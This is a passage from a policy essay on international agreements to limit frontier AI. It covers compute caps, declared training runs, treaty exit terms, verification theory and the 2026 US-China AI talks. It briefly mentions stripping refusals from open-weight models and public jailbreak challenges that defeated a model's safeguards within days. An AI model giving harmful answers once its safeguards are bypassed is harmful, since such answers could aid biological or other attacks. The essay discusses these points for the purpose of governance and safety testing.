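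The rule has no compute threshold, so a small fine-tuning run can't escape it by falling below one. Breakout time has to account for the fastest route to a dangerous capability, whether that is fine-tuning, new tools or training a new model. This is the proposal's main advantage over the draft treaty, but it requires an estimate that nobody can yet make reliably. Negotiators could calculate how much enrichment work Iran had left, but nobody knows how much work it would take to turn a given AI model into a dangerous one, or how much the model itself would speed up that work.

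Self-improving AI and AI-assisted biological attacks may have very different breakout times. Self-improving AI would probably require a large research effort, which a limit on chips would slow. If a public model already knew enough to help with a biological attack, the breakout time would be the few minutes needed to remove its refusals. A two-year minimum breakout time would then be impossible, however few chips anyone held. The proposal can work for biology only if every public model passes a worst-case test.

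The essay acknowledges that governments can destroy closed weights but not public ones. It proposes destroying at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1, so that everyone would have to start again from the best open model. It estimates that open models are six to eight months behind the leading closed ones, and that fully self-improving AI is one to two years away at the current pace. Together, these estimates put the best open model 18 to 32 months from self-improving AI. Destroying the closed models would therefore not guarantee the proposed two to three years, and governments would probably have to cut the number of chips too.

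If someone later published a model above the permitted level, the authority would lower the number of chips that everyone may hold. That would slow anyone trying to build a more capable successor, but it would do little to stop people from running the published model. One reckless developer could also trigger a lower limit for all the others.

### Declaring large training runs

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a more modest agreement. The United States and China would both continue to develop AI, but each would declare in advance any training run above an agreed size and let the other monitor it. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would keep records that they could not alter unnoticed. A joint secretariat would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for access if the two did not match.

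Such an agreement gives each side warning without limiting what either may build. Daley expects it to appeal to both governments only if neither thinks a small lead could become permanent. A government that expected to win outright would have little reason to warn its rival.

Daley doesn't choose a threshold, but any practical one would be too high to cover fine-tuning that takes little compute. To cover the retraining in *Deep Ignorance*, the threshold would have to be about 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the secretariat would then receive declarations from many hospitals and start-ups adapting models for their own use. The design doesn't cover public weights because their training is over. Daley makes a related point about secret runs: if monitors discover one only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

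Declarations could still help defenders prepare for an open model. If developers also had to state whether they planned to publish the weights, other governments could fix important software during the training run and perhaps some months of testing. Like staged release, this would help much less against a biological threat.

### How the limits would end

The draft treaty has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest keeping the limits until researchers have been solving alignment problems for years and there are strong controls on misuse. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* examines more closely how limits might end, assuming a treaty that caps training compute and raises the cap in steps. None of the earlier treaties it surveys, including START and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, specifies conditions under which the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its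 purpose.

The paper recommends an initial five-year period, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. The conditions would have to address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on them by the end of the five years, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it.

One candidate is a test of how well a model resists attempts to make it produce harmful answers. In one example from the paper, testers spent 3,000 hours on a system with ten test cases, and none succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Even a system that withstood such a challenge might not be safe to publish, because the testers did not change its weights. If developers could publish models trained under the higher cap,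 the conditions would also have to include tests done after tampering with the weights.

The paper also considers waiting for a period without serious AI incidents before raising the cap. It points out that somebody who wanted to keep the cap could deliberately cause incidents. Public models would make this easier, since the saboteur would only need to convert one. Raising the cap would also be hard to reverse. If stronger models published under the new cap proved dangerous, the parties could lower the cap again but could not recall the models.

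The paper proposes four months' notice for withdrawal, and the draft treaty proposes twelve. The paper's period is shorter because members would need to leave quickly if a country outside the agreement were catching up. Scher and colleagues are more concerned about a member that leaves in order to race ahead. They would make it hand over or disable its large chip clusters before it left, and other countries could still sabotage or bomb its AI facilities if it then pursued superintelligence. They acknowledge that these terms go beyond past treaties, and that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The terms would make an open breakout take considerably longer if the departing country obeyed them, but a great power probably would not.

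### Which technologies are easier to control

Work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe helps explain why these designs concentrate on chips. They argue that a technology is easier to control when outsiders can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, and when it is not closely integrated into the economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to examine the technology closely, which also reveals many secrets unrelated to weapons when the technology is part of ordinary industry.

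Daley illustrates the theory with two of their examples. Missile silos are large, fixed and fairly easy to recognise from outside. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may use valuable commercial processes. This is one reason the Biological Weapons Convention still has no permanent verification system, although Daley notes that disputes over commercial confidentiality, defence research and export controls also contributed.

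The theory fits several of the earlier cases. Centrifuges for reactor fuel and for weapons look the same, but Iran kept its declared ones in a few specialised plants, where inspectors could examine them closely without learning much about the rest of the economy. Nuclear and conventional sea-launched cruise missiles also look alike, but inspecting them would have exposed other secrets about the ships and submarines that carried them.

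The table applies the same two considerations to AI.

| What a treaty could check | Can outsiders tell permitted from forbidden? | What would close inspection expose? |
|---|---|---|
| Number and location of AI chips | fairly easily for large clusters | how much computing a country has, and where |
| Work that the chips do | only with reliable records or access | commercial, intelligence and military projects |
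| Closed weights | only by testing the model | some of the developer's most valuable secrets |
| Open weights | only by testing each copy | very little, since the original is public |
| Uses of a model | often not, even from the user's questions | users' private and business affairs |

Controls are most likely to work on chips and least likely to work on uses of AI. Daley places large computing clusters somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology, because the buildings are visible but one cluster may serve a chatbot, a research project and an intelligence agency.

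Open weights don't fit the theory very well. Inspecting them reveals none of the developer's secrets, so by that measure they should be easy to control, but anyone can copy and alter them, and inspectors don't know where the altered copies are. A government that wanted more fermenters would have to build or buy them, which takes time and may attract attention. For AI models, ease of copying matters at least as much as the two properties in the theory.

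### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

Baker's 2023 study of nuclear verification is fairly optimistic about verifying rules on AI chips. It concludes that, with enough preparation, governments could reduce the difficulties to a level that nuclear arms control has managed successfully. They would have to develop affordable ways to check what chips have done without exposing secrets, and build a partial verification system early so that they could extend it quickly once they had the political will.

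The chip industry gives this argument some support. Scher and colleagues report that TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the main processors in the most advanced AI chips, and that ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of one essential kind of machine. They think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s or the equivalent, but that clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. They also cite an estimate that monitoring devices built into chips would take two to five years to develop if they had to withstand secret tampering by a capable state.

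One objection is that AI is a general capability, not a weapon that inspectors can count. An inspector who finds ten warheads on a missile knows what the missile can do, but one who finds 10,000 chips can only estimate their owner's computing capacity. The same chips could run a translation service or train a dangerous model.

The objection is weaker against a limit on large training runs than it first appears, because arms treaties have often counted something other than the danger itself. SALT II counted silos instead of missiles, and the Iran deal limited centrifuges and uranium instead of bombs. Such a substitute is useful as long as it remains closely related to the danger. Training compute is a worse substitute than centrifuges because better methods keep changing what a given amount of compute can achieve. The objection seems right for small modifications. Converting a model takes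 so little compute that inspectors could learn almost nothing about it by counting chips, and Baker's argument about chips does not solve that problem.

Daley adds that some nuclear agreements depended partly on each side accepting that the other was its equal and could destroy it. There might be no similar basis for restraint if one country could win the AI race permanently. Daley therefore takes verification methods from arms control, but does not assume that the two governments have the same reasons to agree as the parties to nuclear agreements did.

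#### Monitoring that exposes secrets

Daley mainly argues that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. Even a series of simple compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine the reports with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers, and store them until it had better software to analyse them. A government that fears this will provide less data. The other side will then be less certain that the government is complying and will ask for more access, which makes the fear worse.

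Negotiators had a similar problem in early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, not findings from seismology. Opponents of a ban could also point out that a country could cheat by muffling an explosion in a large underground cavity, though this was difficult. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

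Daley proposes letting the inspected party verify what monitors collect, keep and pass on. Researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six limited tasks, but whether this would work against a determined state is still conjecture. Daley also wants the two sides to test monitoring methods together before they negotiate. Scientists did this for two decades before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and joint testing for AI would have to go much faster.

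A treaty that tried to detect small modifications to AI models would considerably increase the risk of leaks. It would have to collect records from ordinary businesses, universities and perhaps home computers, and each record could leak.

### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China are still far from negotiating anything like these designs. They agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials valued the talks partly for what Washington could learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Motives like this are reasonable, but they make the other side cautious about sharing information.

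The American and Chinese governments both have a reason to keep dangerous models from criminals and terrorists, who could threaten either country. An agreement to do so would not require them to inspect each other's military programmes, but it would probably require limits on publishing the weights of the most capable models. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted in September that Beijing was using open-source AI to win over the rest of the world. The American testing framework had left out open models in August, so neither government was in a strong position to ask the other to limit publication.

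At the September talks, the United States and China proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington a few days later, they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold the next round of their dialogue in November, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. They did not sign a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

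An incident channel between two governments could help if a criminal group attacked with a modified model. The government that noticed the attack first could warn the other, which would shorten detection time and perhaps prevent either from blaming the other. The channel would not stop the group from obtaining or converting the model.

On 10 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the United States and China had exchanged views at a technical level but had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). Trump and Xi met again later that month in Shenzhen. Their public positions were far apart, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions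 that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, by 28 November, neither the US nor the Chinese government had explained how that commitment would work. The commitment concerns how armed forces use AI, which is among the hardest things for an outsider to check. The two governments do not appear to have published any terms for keeping dangerous models from non-state groups, or for limiting what people may do with weights that are already public.
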